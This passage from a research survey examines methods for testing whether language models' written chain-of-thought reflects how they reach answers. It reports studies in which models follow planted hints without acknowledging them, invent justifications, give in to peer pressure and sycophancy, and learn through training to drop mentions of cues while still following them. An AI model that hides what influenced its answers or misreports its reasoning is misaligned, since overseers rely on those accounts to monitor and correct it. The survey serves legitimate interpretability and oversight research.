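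Ambiguous questions also make the written steps hard to check. Suppose someone asks, "Which is the first ferry?" when Calder leaves first but Harrow arrives first. The rationale "Calder leaves at 9:00 and Harrow at 9:10, so the answer is Calder" is sound if "first" means first to leave, but irrelevant if it means first to arrive. The model has to choose one meaning to translate the rationale into logic, and the solver's result holds only for that meaning.

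These checks cannot show how the model reached its answer. The wrong ferry rationale fails at step 2 whether the error there led to the wrong answer or the model produced the steps to fit an answer it had already reached. A rationale with correct sums passes even if it omits the influence of a passenger's remark.

*NSF-CoT*, by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, therefore combines a logical check of each step with a separate test of influence. The method translates the supplied facts and the reasoning steps into simple logical statements. It also estimates which facts the model relied on as it wrote each step, by working out what would have happened without them. In the ferry case, this test could reveal the influence of the passenger's remark, which checking the sums would not reveal.

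## Removing or altering steps to test whether the answer depends on them

Researchers can test whether a model used the steps it wrote by changing the rationale and having the model answer again. If the answer stays the same whatever the rationale contains, the rationale probably had little effect on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests of this kind. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses all four, but only as proxies for faithfulness.

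### Four ways to alter a rationale

Lanham and colleagues worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 rationales for each question, with an average length of four sentences. A rationale for the ferry question could look like this:

> Harrow leaves at 9:10 and takes 40 minutes. So it arrives at 9:50. Calder leaves at 9:00 and takes 55 minutes. So it arrives at 9:55. The answer is Harrow.

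In *early answering*, researchers cut the rationale off after each sentence and make the model answer. Datta and colleagues later did the same. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences didn't change that answer, which counts against the rationale's faithfulness.

In *adding mistakes*, a second model puts an error into one sentence of the reasoning, and the tested model continues from that sentence. If the answer doesn't change, that is evidence against faithfulness. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The inserted error changed 24% to 20%. The tested model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, the correct answer it had given before.

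An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the rationale or corrected the mistake in it. Cox and colleagues point out that a user would arguably want the model to return to the right answer, yet this test counts doing so as unfaithful.

*Paraphrasing* changes the wording of the rationale but keeps its meaning. A model that can't see the question rewords the first part, and the tested model writes the rest. Lower accuracy would suggest that the original wording carried information that a reader couldn't see, such as a code in the choice of words. The researchers did not reword the ending because it usually states the answer. Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost all the tasks.

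The fourth test replaces the whole rationale with *filler*, a string of dots. Every extra token gives a model more computation before it answers, so a rationale could help even if its content were irrelevant. If dots raised accuracy, the model might be doing useful computation that its rationales don't show. Lanham and colleagues found no such gain, and accuracy on some tasks fell slightly. Later studies often use filler only to remove the rationale. An unchanged answer is then evidence against the rationale's faithfulness.

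### Variation across tasks and model sizes

For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues cut or altered the rationale at different points and plotted how often the model still gave its original answer for each point. The area above that curve is 0 if the answer never changes, and it grows as more answers change.

| Task | Rationale cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without a rationale | Accuracy with one |
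|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Academic and professional knowledge (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| School science, harder (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
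| School science, easier (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets. A rationale can change answers without making them more accurate. On logic questions, the rationale often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by about five.

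The researchers also compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, using a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a rationale. On seven of the eight tasks, the largest model changed its answer less often than a 13-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often with larger models and with easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a less capable model. The models are long out of date, but it still matters whether the measure supported that advice.

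### Scores that follow accuracy

Two answers to the same question can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a rationale, so the two answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions. A very low score was almost guaranteed, however the model used its rationales. On algebra, accuracy was low enough that the answers could differ much more often.

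Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of model sizes with three families of open models. Some small models gave the same answer with and without a rationale, which looked like post-hoc reasoning. But they also tended to pick the same letter after the researchers shuffled the options, so their consistency came largely from a preference for certain letters. To correct for this, the researchers calculated

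normalised score = P(same answer with and without a rationale) / P(same letter after shuffling),

where both answers in the second probability come without a rationale. A model that always picks (A) scores 1/1 = 1. A model that always picks the right one of four options scores 1/0.25 = 4, because shuffling leaves the right option at the same letter a quarter of the time.

A straight-line fit between the score and accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation before the correction, but 74% after it. If the corrected score really measured faithfulness, a model's rationales would become less faithful almost automatically as its answers improved. Bentham and colleagues reject that conclusion and advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

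Some of the 74% probably comes from the correction itself, because the divisor shrinks as a model gets better at choosing the right option after its letter changes. The raw score has the same problem, as the ARC Easy results show. The raw score's overall correlation with accuracy was weak partly because small models that tended to pick the same letter also gave unchanged answers.

### Deleting one step at a time

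A more detailed test deletes each step separately and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. Angdembay and colleagues examine the version in the dataset by Shen and colleagues. For a rationale with T steps and a final answer a, the score is

(1/T) × Σ<sub>i</sub> |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except i)|.

Researchers usually interpret a higher score as a sign of a more faithful rationale, because the answer depends on more of what the model wrote. Two invented rationales, each with four steps, show how this interpretation can be wrong. The table gives the probability of the model's answer.

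| Rationale | All steps | Without step 1 | Without step 2 | Without step 3 | Without step 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model can work out the answer again | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Rationale tied to a planted answer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

In the first case the changes are 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03, which average 0.0275. In the second they are 0.40, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, which average 0.35.

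The first model might be answering Harrow from the two arrival times. If the researchers delete "So it arrives at 9:50", the model can add 40 minutes to 9:10 again, because both figures are in the question. The second model might be answering Calder because of the passenger's remark, while inventing a delay for Harrow in its rationale and never mentioning the passenger. Without the invented delay, the times in the question favour Harrow again, and the model's confidence in Calder drops. The score is more than ten times higher for the second rationale, which omits the remark that might have caused the answer.

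Angdembay and colleagues offer this as a plausible reason why the score tended to rank rationales backwards compared with human labels. The score correctly reflects that the second answer depends on the text, which makes the rationale causally faithful. The error is to infer that the rationale also reveals why the model chose Calder.

The low score in the first case is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the model could reach its answer with any single step removed. If two steps both give Harrow's arrival time, deleting either one leaves the other in place, even if the model needs one of them. Averaging can also hide an essential step. In a rationale of 20 steps, if removing one step lowers the probability by 0.80 and removing any of the others makes no difference, the score is only 0.04.

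The formula also ignores the direction of each change, so a step that lowers the model's confidence in its answer raises the score as much as one that supports the answer. Such steps occur. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupted individual steps and measured how far confidence in the answer fell. In three model families, steps beyond the first 70% to 85% of the rationale had little or negative effect on the answer.

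### Removing a rationale or replacing it

In two tests, Cox and colleagues took 50 outputs with right answers for each of their 20 combinations of model and task. They replaced the rationale either with an ellipsis or with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer.

Misleading rationales often changed the answer, while the ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in all but two combinations. Both exceptions involved judging whether sentences about sport were plausible. In the larger one, Gemma-2-9B changed 52% of its answers. Reasoning also raised its accuracy on that task from 77.8% to 89.0%, so its answers there seem to have depended on the rationale.

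An ellipsis removes information, so it tests whether the model needs the rationale to reach its answer. A misleading rationale adds an argument for the other answer, so it tests whether text in the prompt can override what the model would otherwise say. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't need notes to say so, but notes that argue confidently for Sydney might still change their mind. That change wouldn't show that their original answer came from notes.

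The same reasoning applies to Lanham and colleagues' inserted mistakes, which both remove a correct statement and add a false one. Adding a mistake gave a higher figure than cutting the rationale short on all eight of their tasks. The size of the gap means little because the two curves cover slightly different ranges, but its direction is consistent with false statements having an effect beyond the loss of the correct ones.

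Tests that remove reasoning can disagree. On logical deduction, Gemma-2-9B scored 89.6% with reasoning and 65.4% when its exemplars and output contained none, so at least 27% of the answers it got right with reasoning must have been wrong without it. But the ellipsis changed at most 20% of its right answers on that task. With 50 outputs, the difference could be due to chance or to the change to the exemplars.

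### Testing the metrics on known cases

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check their tests, because they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers. One solution is to construct cases in which researchers know which of two explanations is faithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, by Zaman and Srivastava, does this by changing the facts a model uses, mostly by stating a false one in the prompt.

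Suppose one copy of a model stores Berlin as the capital of France and another stores London. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A useful faithfulness metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Its accuracy is the share of such pairs it ranks correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

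Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that combine several facts, which gives eight results for each test. The last column shows averages calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Lowest result | Highest result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Filler | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
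| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, but it was significantly better than guessing in only five of the eight cases. The filler test had both the highest and the lowest result in the table. On fact-checking, it ranked the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time with Qwen but only 28% of the time with Gemma, so a good result on one model is little reason to trust the test on another. One possible reason is that cut-off sentences and rows of dots are unlike ordinary text, so the model's confidence may fall because the input is strange, whether or not the answer depended on the missing words.

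These figures are for versions of the tests that measure changes in the model's confidence. Versions that record only whether the answer changed did far worse. Early answering's score fell from 0.75 to 0.03 on fact-checking with Qwen. Two explanations receive the same score if neither changes the answer, and a tie counts as a failure, so the 0.03 doesn't mean that the simpler version ranked 97% of pairs backwards.

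The capital example also shows why removing steps works poorly as a test here. A copy that takes Berlin to be the capital can answer no without any explanation, so deleting the faithful explanation needn't affect the answer more than deleting the unfaithful one. This is the same problem of a model being able to work out the answer again, but in a case where we know which explanation is faithful.

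One weakness of the constructed cases is that the researchers wrote most of the explanations to fit the changed facts instead of using the models' own. They also checked which of the two explanations was more predictable to each model. It was nearly always the supposedly faithful one on fact-checking, but less than half of the time on analogies, so the analogy labels are doubtful. Results on explanations that Qwen wrote itself were generally lower still.

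A second set of known cases gave a similar result. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which a model's output can reveal which intermediate calculations it must have made. Angdembay and colleagues report that tests based on altering the rationale had AUROCs below 0.5 on these tasks. In both studies, however, the known cases come from particular kinds of question, so a metric could do better or worse on ordinary rationales.

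Zaman and Srivastava still recommend tests that corrupt the rationale as part of a wider set of methods, alongside their analysis of direct and indirect effects. This recommendation is consistent with their earlier results if researchers treat each test as evidence of one kind of dependence and don't use its score to certify individual rationales.

### Erasing knowledge instead of text

Bentham and colleagues suspected that capable models store the content of many reasoning steps in their parameters (the numbers set during training) and can use it without the written steps. They proposed altering that stored knowledge instead of the text. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, by Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, describes such a method, which erases the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and measures the effect on the answer.

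A model asked whether Aristotle used a laptop might include the step "Aristotle died in 322 BC" in its reasoning. Deleting that step should make little difference if the date is also stored in the model's parameters. If erasing the date from the parameters changes the answer, the answer probably depended on it, as the rationale implied. The thesis calls this parametric faithfulness, and uses "contextual" for tests that alter the text.

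The method deals with one cause of misleadingly low scores, but it suits remembered facts better than calculations. Harrow's arrival time, for example, comes from figures in the question, so there is no stored fact to erase. An answer could also change because the erasure damaged related knowledge, so it is important to compare the result with that of erasing something irrelevant.

### Dependence between the steps

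Liu and colleagues apply removal within the rationale. They compare how the model predicts each step, and the answer, when given all the earlier steps and when given only those that justify that step or answer. The unfaithful share introduced in the first section is based on this difference.

Steps can also be divided into those that lead to the answer and those on side branches. In Qwen3-30B's solutions to MATH problems, side branches accounted for 36% of the dependence. When the researchers deleted all the side-branch steps and generated the answers again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. A step can therefore have a measurable influence on other text while barely affecting accuracy.

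Liu and colleagues tested the unfaithful share by giving models private information and telling them not to mention it. In one condition, the information was the model's own earlier answer, with a note that an expert considered it correct. In another, it was an outline of the solution. The table shows the unfaithful share for Qwen3-30B, in per cent.

| Dataset | Answer only: no hint | Answer only: endorsed answer | Whole output: no hint | Whole output: outline |
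|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.1 | 5.0 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder maths) | 2.9 | 6.2 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (combining facts) | 5.5 | 7.7 | 26.0 | 32.8 |

The scores rose where the researchers expected, for the final step when the prompt endorsed an answer and for the reasoning as a whole when it gave an outline. But most of the increases were small, probably because the measure can detect a hint in the prompt only indirectly. It would also be hard to judge a single output from an average shift of two or three points.

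The answer's unfaithful share was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 (1 would mean that the share always rose with uncertainty). This may reflect the earlier problem that hiding some steps barely changes the prediction when a model is sure of its answer, which leaves little dependence to detect. The measure also relies on another capable language model to identify which steps justify which, although the main results held when the researchers changed that model.

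## Comparing answers and reasons across changed prompts

An auditor can edit the prompt instead of the rationale and let the model write a new rationale. If an edit that shouldn't matter changes the answer, the answer may have depended on something other than the merits of the question. The planted-cue experiment uses the same logic, but its researchers know which cue they added. An auditor who doesn't know which features of an ordinary few-shot prompt mislead the model has to vary several. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models whose activations are private.

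### A prompt audit

For a doubtful answer, an audit could have these steps:

1. Run the original prompt many times, to see how much the answers vary when nothing changes.
2. Run the question without exemplars.
3. Replace the exemplars with several other sets for the same kind of task.
4. Reorder the answer options, and compare the chosen options by content instead of by letter.
5. Balance the exemplars, so that no label, position or other feature goes with the right answer more often than its alternatives.
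6. Reverse the question, so that the right answer changes in a known way.
7. Compare the premises in the rationales as well as the answers.

The ferry prompt from the first section contains an accidental pattern that such an audit could reveal. In both exemplars, the vehicle that leaves later arrives first. Suppose a user changes the final question so that the Harrow ferry takes 50 minutes instead of 40. Harrow now arrives at 10:00, five minutes after Calder, so the right answer is Calder. The model answers Harrow, and its rationale puts Harrow's arrival at 9:50. This could be a simple slip, or the pattern could have pushed the model towards the later departure. The auditor collects 100 outputs from each version of the prompt, with these invented results:

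| Prompt | Outputs with Harrow arriving first | Outputs with Harrow arriving at 9:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 52 |
| Original, second batch | 57 | 50 |
| No exemplars | 12 | 10 |
| New exemplars, later departure always wins | 58 | 49 |
| New exemplars, later departure wins half of the time | 15 | 12 |
| Ferries listed in the opposite order | 56 | 48 |
| "Which arrives last?" | 55 | 47 |

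With 100 outputs per prompt, differences of up to about 14 points could be due to chance. The error therefore became clearly less common in only two versions, one without exemplars and one with balanced exemplars. Removing the exemplars also removes the format and method they supply, so the first result alone doesn't show what caused the error. The balanced exemplars supply both, so the drop from 60 to 15 suggests that the pattern caused it. An auditor who tried only one new set of exemplars, and happened to choose one with the same pattern, would have missed the problem.

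The reversed question rules out another explanation, that the model simply tended to output the word "Harrow". If so, it would also tend to name Harrow as the last to arrive. Instead, 55 outputs named Calder, which is the same mistake about the order of arrival.

Changing the exemplars also changed the premises. The share of outputs that added 50 minutes to 9:10 and got 9:50 fell from 52% to 12%, although the sum is the same in every version. If none of the rationales mentions departure order, most of the original errors are probably rationalised. Perhaps 15 of the 60 would have happened anyway, but the audit can't identify which ones. It also can't show whether the pattern led the model to the wrong sum first or to the wrong answer first.

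Reading the rationales without comparing the answers could mislead an auditor. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited the facts behind simulated decisions and checked which edits the models mentioned. When the researchers raised a stated probability, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Other edits changed decisions without appearing in the rationales.

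### Telling cue effects from random variation

Models usually choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had answered wrongly, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the outputs in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. Many of these switches could have happened by chance, even though each looked like a clear case of an unacknowledged cue, because the model solved 59% of the problems in a single fresh attempt without the hint.

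Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Thought Branches*, the study behind the essay on nudged reasoning. They asked the model each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. Some chance results still pass this threshold. If a model chooses the hinted option 30% of the time under both prompts, two batches of 100 will show a rise of at least 10 points about 7% of the time.

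Repeated sampling also reveals differences in the reasoning that a single rationale cannot. In the same study, the word "Wait", which often introduces a recheck of an earlier step, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

A second request can change an answer even if it contains no new information. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested whether models that answer questions about images give in when other models disagree with them. Some also changed their answers when the researchers asked for a final answer without showing them anything new. Without that control, the study would have counted these changes as effects of peer pressure. One model reported 0.99 confidence both before and after abandoning a correct answer, so its stated confidence didn't signal the error. Its justification for the new answer described three holes that weren't in the image.

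Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change a model's answer, even without random sampling. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested reworded factual and mathematical questions on 13 models, which always chose the most likely next token. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 percentage points, but up to 23% of individual answers went from right to wrong or the reverse, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results. Human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of the rewordings kept exactly the same meaning, so changes in meaning explain only a small part of the inconsistency.

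An audit should include a few harmless rewordings of the prompt as well as repeated runs of the same prompt. A change to the exemplars is suspicious only if it shifts the answers more than either control does.

### Option order and exemplar labels

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, moved the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every position. They counted an answer as changed if the model didn't choose the same content each time. The table gives percentages, and the figures with reasoning are calculated from the published differences.

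| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Answers changed, no reasoning | Accuracy, with reasoning | Answers changed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 89.1 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 65.6 | 53.3 |

Written reasoning made GPT-4.1 mini more stable but had little effect on the other two. With Llama, it nearly eliminated the differences in average accuracy between positions, yet more than half of the answers still changed. An auditor who checked only whether the model was equally accurate on (A), (B), (C) and (D) would have missed these changes. These models are older or smaller, but *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) also reports a strong position bias in GPT-6 Luna on a task that involves working out where a picture was taken.

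Unbalanced exemplar labels can have a large effect in one direction and none in the other. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers in a sample from one dataset. When three of the four exemplars were acceptances, the model accepted 86.0%. With balanced exemplars or three rejections, it accepted between 55.0% and 58.0%. An auditor who tried only the prompt with three rejections would have concluded that the balance of labels didn't matter. The set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types, which may explain part of the jump.

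The same study shows why one replacement set of exemplars isn't enough. With a single exemplar in the prompt, accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five random choices of exemplar. That range was larger than the average difference between any two of the prompting methods Ahmad and colleagues compared.

### Paired questions without planted cues

Reversed questions can also test a model on a large scale. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) uses pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with no cue added to either. One answer must be yes and the other no, so a model that answers yes to both contradicts itself.

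For each property, such as the release dates of films, they generated up to 100 pairs per type of comparison. They left out obscure subjects, chose values that were close but didn't overlap, and removed questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. This left 4,834 pairs.

Random mistakes can also produce contradictions, so the researchers checked whether the errors favoured one answer. For example, if a model tended to answer yes when asked whether one film came out later than another, a pair of questions could count as unfaithful only if the model did worse on the one whose correct answer was no.

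The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or only about two pairs, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. Some newer and stronger models had higher rates than their predecessors.

A biased pair shows that the wording of the question influenced the answer, but an auditor still has to compare the premises in the two rationales. If both rationales give the same two release dates, at least one of the contradictory answers doesn't follow from its rationale. If a date differs, the wording may have affected what the model recalled, and the false date may have led to the wrong answer.

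Reversing a question can also make it harder. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of 350 groups of logically related questions, and that chain-of-thought prompting made no difference. On nested negations, it was consistent only half the time. Swapping two names is therefore a cleaner test than adding "not", because the model may misread the negation.

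### Training models to ignore cues

If a model should give the same answer with and without a cue, developers can train it to do so. Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training for this purpose. The model first answers a question without the cue. Training then makes that same response, including its rationale, more likely when the cue is present. It does this by minimising

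loss = −log P(y | x<sub>h</sub>),

where y is the response to the original question and x<sub>h</sub> is the question with the cue. Nobody has to supply the right answer, because the model's own response is the target.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on a single cue, a user's suggestion of an answer. The training reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86%, and from cues not in the training data by 37% on average. Coherent rationales for the cued answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1% of outputs.

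The method also works on larger models. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller Gemma models. The models resisted wrong suggestions from users more often, without losing accuracy on MMLU. Training on responses written by GPT-3.5 generally worked less well than training on each model's own responses.

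But a consistent answer can still be wrong. Gupta and colleagues included 239 training questions on which the cue pointed to the right answer. On 144 of them, Gemma-2-2B's response without the cue gave a different answer, so the training target was wrong. Every training cue came before the question, and the benefit was usually much smaller when a cue came after the answer options. Exemplars come before the question, which should help, but the training also transferred less well to other kinds of cue, including wrongly labelled exemplars and black squares.

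### Losing the mention of the cue

A response written without a cue in the prompt won't mention one. Training a model to reproduce that response when the cue is present therefore discourages it from mentioning the cue as well as from following it. If the training is more effective at stopping the model from mentioning the cue than from following it, the model still gives the cued answer, but its stated reasoning no longer includes the cue.

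Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained the models with one cue, an argument for a wrong option, as in one of the earlier GPT-3.5 tests. They then tested the models on that cue and five others, using questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Among the answers that still switched to the cued option, the share that mentioned the cue fell substantially, both for the training cue and for the other cues on average, so these errors were more likely to be rationalised. This didn't happen in a control version trained on two copies of the question without a cue, so ordinary fine-tuning wasn't the reason.

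Their alternative, rate matching, compares how often the model gives an answer and ignores how it explains it. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without. Each output i with the cue then earns the reward

r<sub>i</sub> = −(p<sub>h</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)(T<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>h</sub>),

where p<sub>h</sub> is the share of outputs that give the cued answer when the cue is present, p<sub>0</sub> is the share without the cue, and T<sub>i</sub> is 1 if output i gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't.

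For example, suppose the model chooses the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without. An output that gives the cued answer gets a reward of −(0.35)(0.60) = −0.21. Any other output gets −(0.35)(−0.40) = +0.14. Training lowers the first rate until it matches the second, when both rewards are zero. An output that gives the cued answer gets the same reward whether or not it mentions the cue, so the reward doesn't directly favour leaving the cue out.

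Rate matching reduced the influence of the training cue less than the original method did. On the other five cues, it did as well as the original method with Llama and better with GPT-OSS, where the original method produced no overall improvement. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce mentions of any of those five cues in either model, and GPT-OSS mentioned black squares more often than before.

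The protection isn't complete, because GPT-OSS did become less likely to mention the training cue. If a model rarely mentions a cue without following it, penalising the answer also penalises the mention. Imran and colleagues cite earlier research showing that rewards based only on final outputs can change what a model writes in its reasoning. They judged each switch from one output with the cue and one without, so some switches were probably random. They also counted indirect references as mentions, and a reader who didn't know about the cue could easily miss these.

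Rate matching also needs far more computation per question. It used only 64 questions but required 128 outputs per question for each of the two prompts, or 16,384 in total. The original method used 2,048 training questions with one response each, plus the same number of general examples.

### Errors that survive every change

A model that is wrong in the same way under every prompt passes the audit. In the ferry example, a model that always read "takes 50 minutes" as "takes 40 minutes" would give the same wrong answer and consistent rationales with or without exemplars, whatever their pattern.

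Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 of its sampled answers. These repeated errors did not become rarer in larger models, although other errors did. A detector that measures disagreement between samples had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. The 15 answers were sampled from a single prompt, so changing the exemplars might have exposed some of the repeated errors.

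Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For Qwen3-32B on MATH problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, but disagreement between answers was less likely to expose those that remained.

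Asking a different model can help detect repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B also repeated the error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made the same error every time. Disagreement would be a reason to check further, though it wouldn't show which model was right.

Consistency training could make this blind spot larger. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models that researchers had deliberately given faults. The training suppressed some unstable faults but strengthened more coherent ones, especially sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A fault that appears both with and without the prompt change is already consistent, so the training does not penalise it.

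A bias towards one answer letter can also look like resistance to cues. After rate matching, Gupta and colleagues' Gemma model answered (D) on 54% of questions when given no cue. A model with this bias will often fail to follow a cue for (B), whether or not its answer depends on the question's content. Moving the options to different letters would reveal the bias.

Some cues have no neutral version to compare with. A multiple-choice question must list its options in some order, so an auditor can average over different orders but can't see how the model would answer with no order. Rate matching can in principle train a model to behave the same way across all the orders by using their average rate as the target, but Imran and colleagues didn't test this.

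Hiding the options changes the task. Hanna and Feng had models write an answer first and then matched it to an option. With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the share of changed answers by 7.6 percentage points and barely affected accuracy, but with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell by 5.8 points and stability didn't improve. They also had models score each option separately, which removes the order. But a model can't judge "all of the above" without seeing the other options, and accuracy on questions with options of this kind was 12 to 23 points lower than with the full list.

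## Why detection is weakest when the answer is wrong

A prompt audit needs many fresh outputs, but a reader often has only one question, one rationale and one answer. Testing a detector on single rationales requires a collection that people have already labelled, such as FaithCoT-Bench, which supplied the counts of right and wrong answers in the first section. Angdembay and colleagues used it to show that much of the detectors' apparent success came from separating right answers from wrong ones, and that most detectors failed when tested only on wrong answers.

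### The benchmark and its labels

Shen and colleagues took 100 questions each from LogiQA (logic puzzles from a Chinese civil service exam), AQuA (algebra problems) and TruthfulQA (factual questions that invite common misconceptions). They added the biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 378. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered them step by step.

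The two annotators worked in three rounds. They first labelled each rationale separately, noting their confidence and the faulty steps. They then discussed the uncertain and disputed cases, and finally checked each other's labels and discarded any case they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, but discussing and discarding cases must have raised it.

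Their instructions were to judge whether the reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer, not whether the answer was right. They looked for four signs of post-hoc rationalisation, such as confidence without support, and four kinds of break in the logic, such as unexplained reversals.

For one question, the model had to give the surname of a "Bernie" who became famous for a controversial act in the mid-1980s. It correctly answered Goetz, but supported the answer with an invented incident in which a woman bit a man on the New York subway. The annotators marked the rationale unfaithful because it gave no reason for the final choice, and their suspicion seems fair.

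Another label is harder to defend. When asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and correctly concluded that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators marked this answer unfaithful, saying it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows from the etymology.

### The original ranking of detectors

Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors. Two were simple baselines, five changed the rationale or the answer options, two used the model's token probabilities, and two were model judges. The main score was

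F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged rationales that are unfaithful and R is the share of unfaithful rationales that the detector flags.

A judge that assessed the faithfulness of the whole rationale had the highest F1 in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. A judge that looked for errors in individual steps came first in two more, but it usually did worse than the whole-rationale judge, scoring 59.4 against 77.7 for Llama on the logic puzzles. This is probably because honest errors also contain wrong steps.

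Both judges scored lower on rationales from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more deceptively plausible rationales. But F1 also falls when unfaithful rationales are rarer. On algebra, random guessing scored 37.4 on Llama's rationales and 13.6 on Gemini's. The whole-rationale judge's kappa also fell, from 0.63 to 0.45, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

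The benchmark paper also reported a weak correlation of 0.29 between right answers and faithful rationales. It didn't score the detectors separately on right and wrong answers.

### A wrong answer as a warning sign

Angdembay and colleagues did so, using 1,303 labelled rationales from the benchmark's public release. Of the 340 labelled unfaithful, 233 (69%) accompany wrong answers. Suppose someone with the answer key ignores the rationales and flags every wrong answer. This catches 69% of the unfaithful rationales and clears 682 of the 963 faithful ones, or 71%. For a detector that can only say yes or no, the AUROC is the average of these two shares:

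AUROC = (233/340 + 682/963) / 2 ≈ 0.70.

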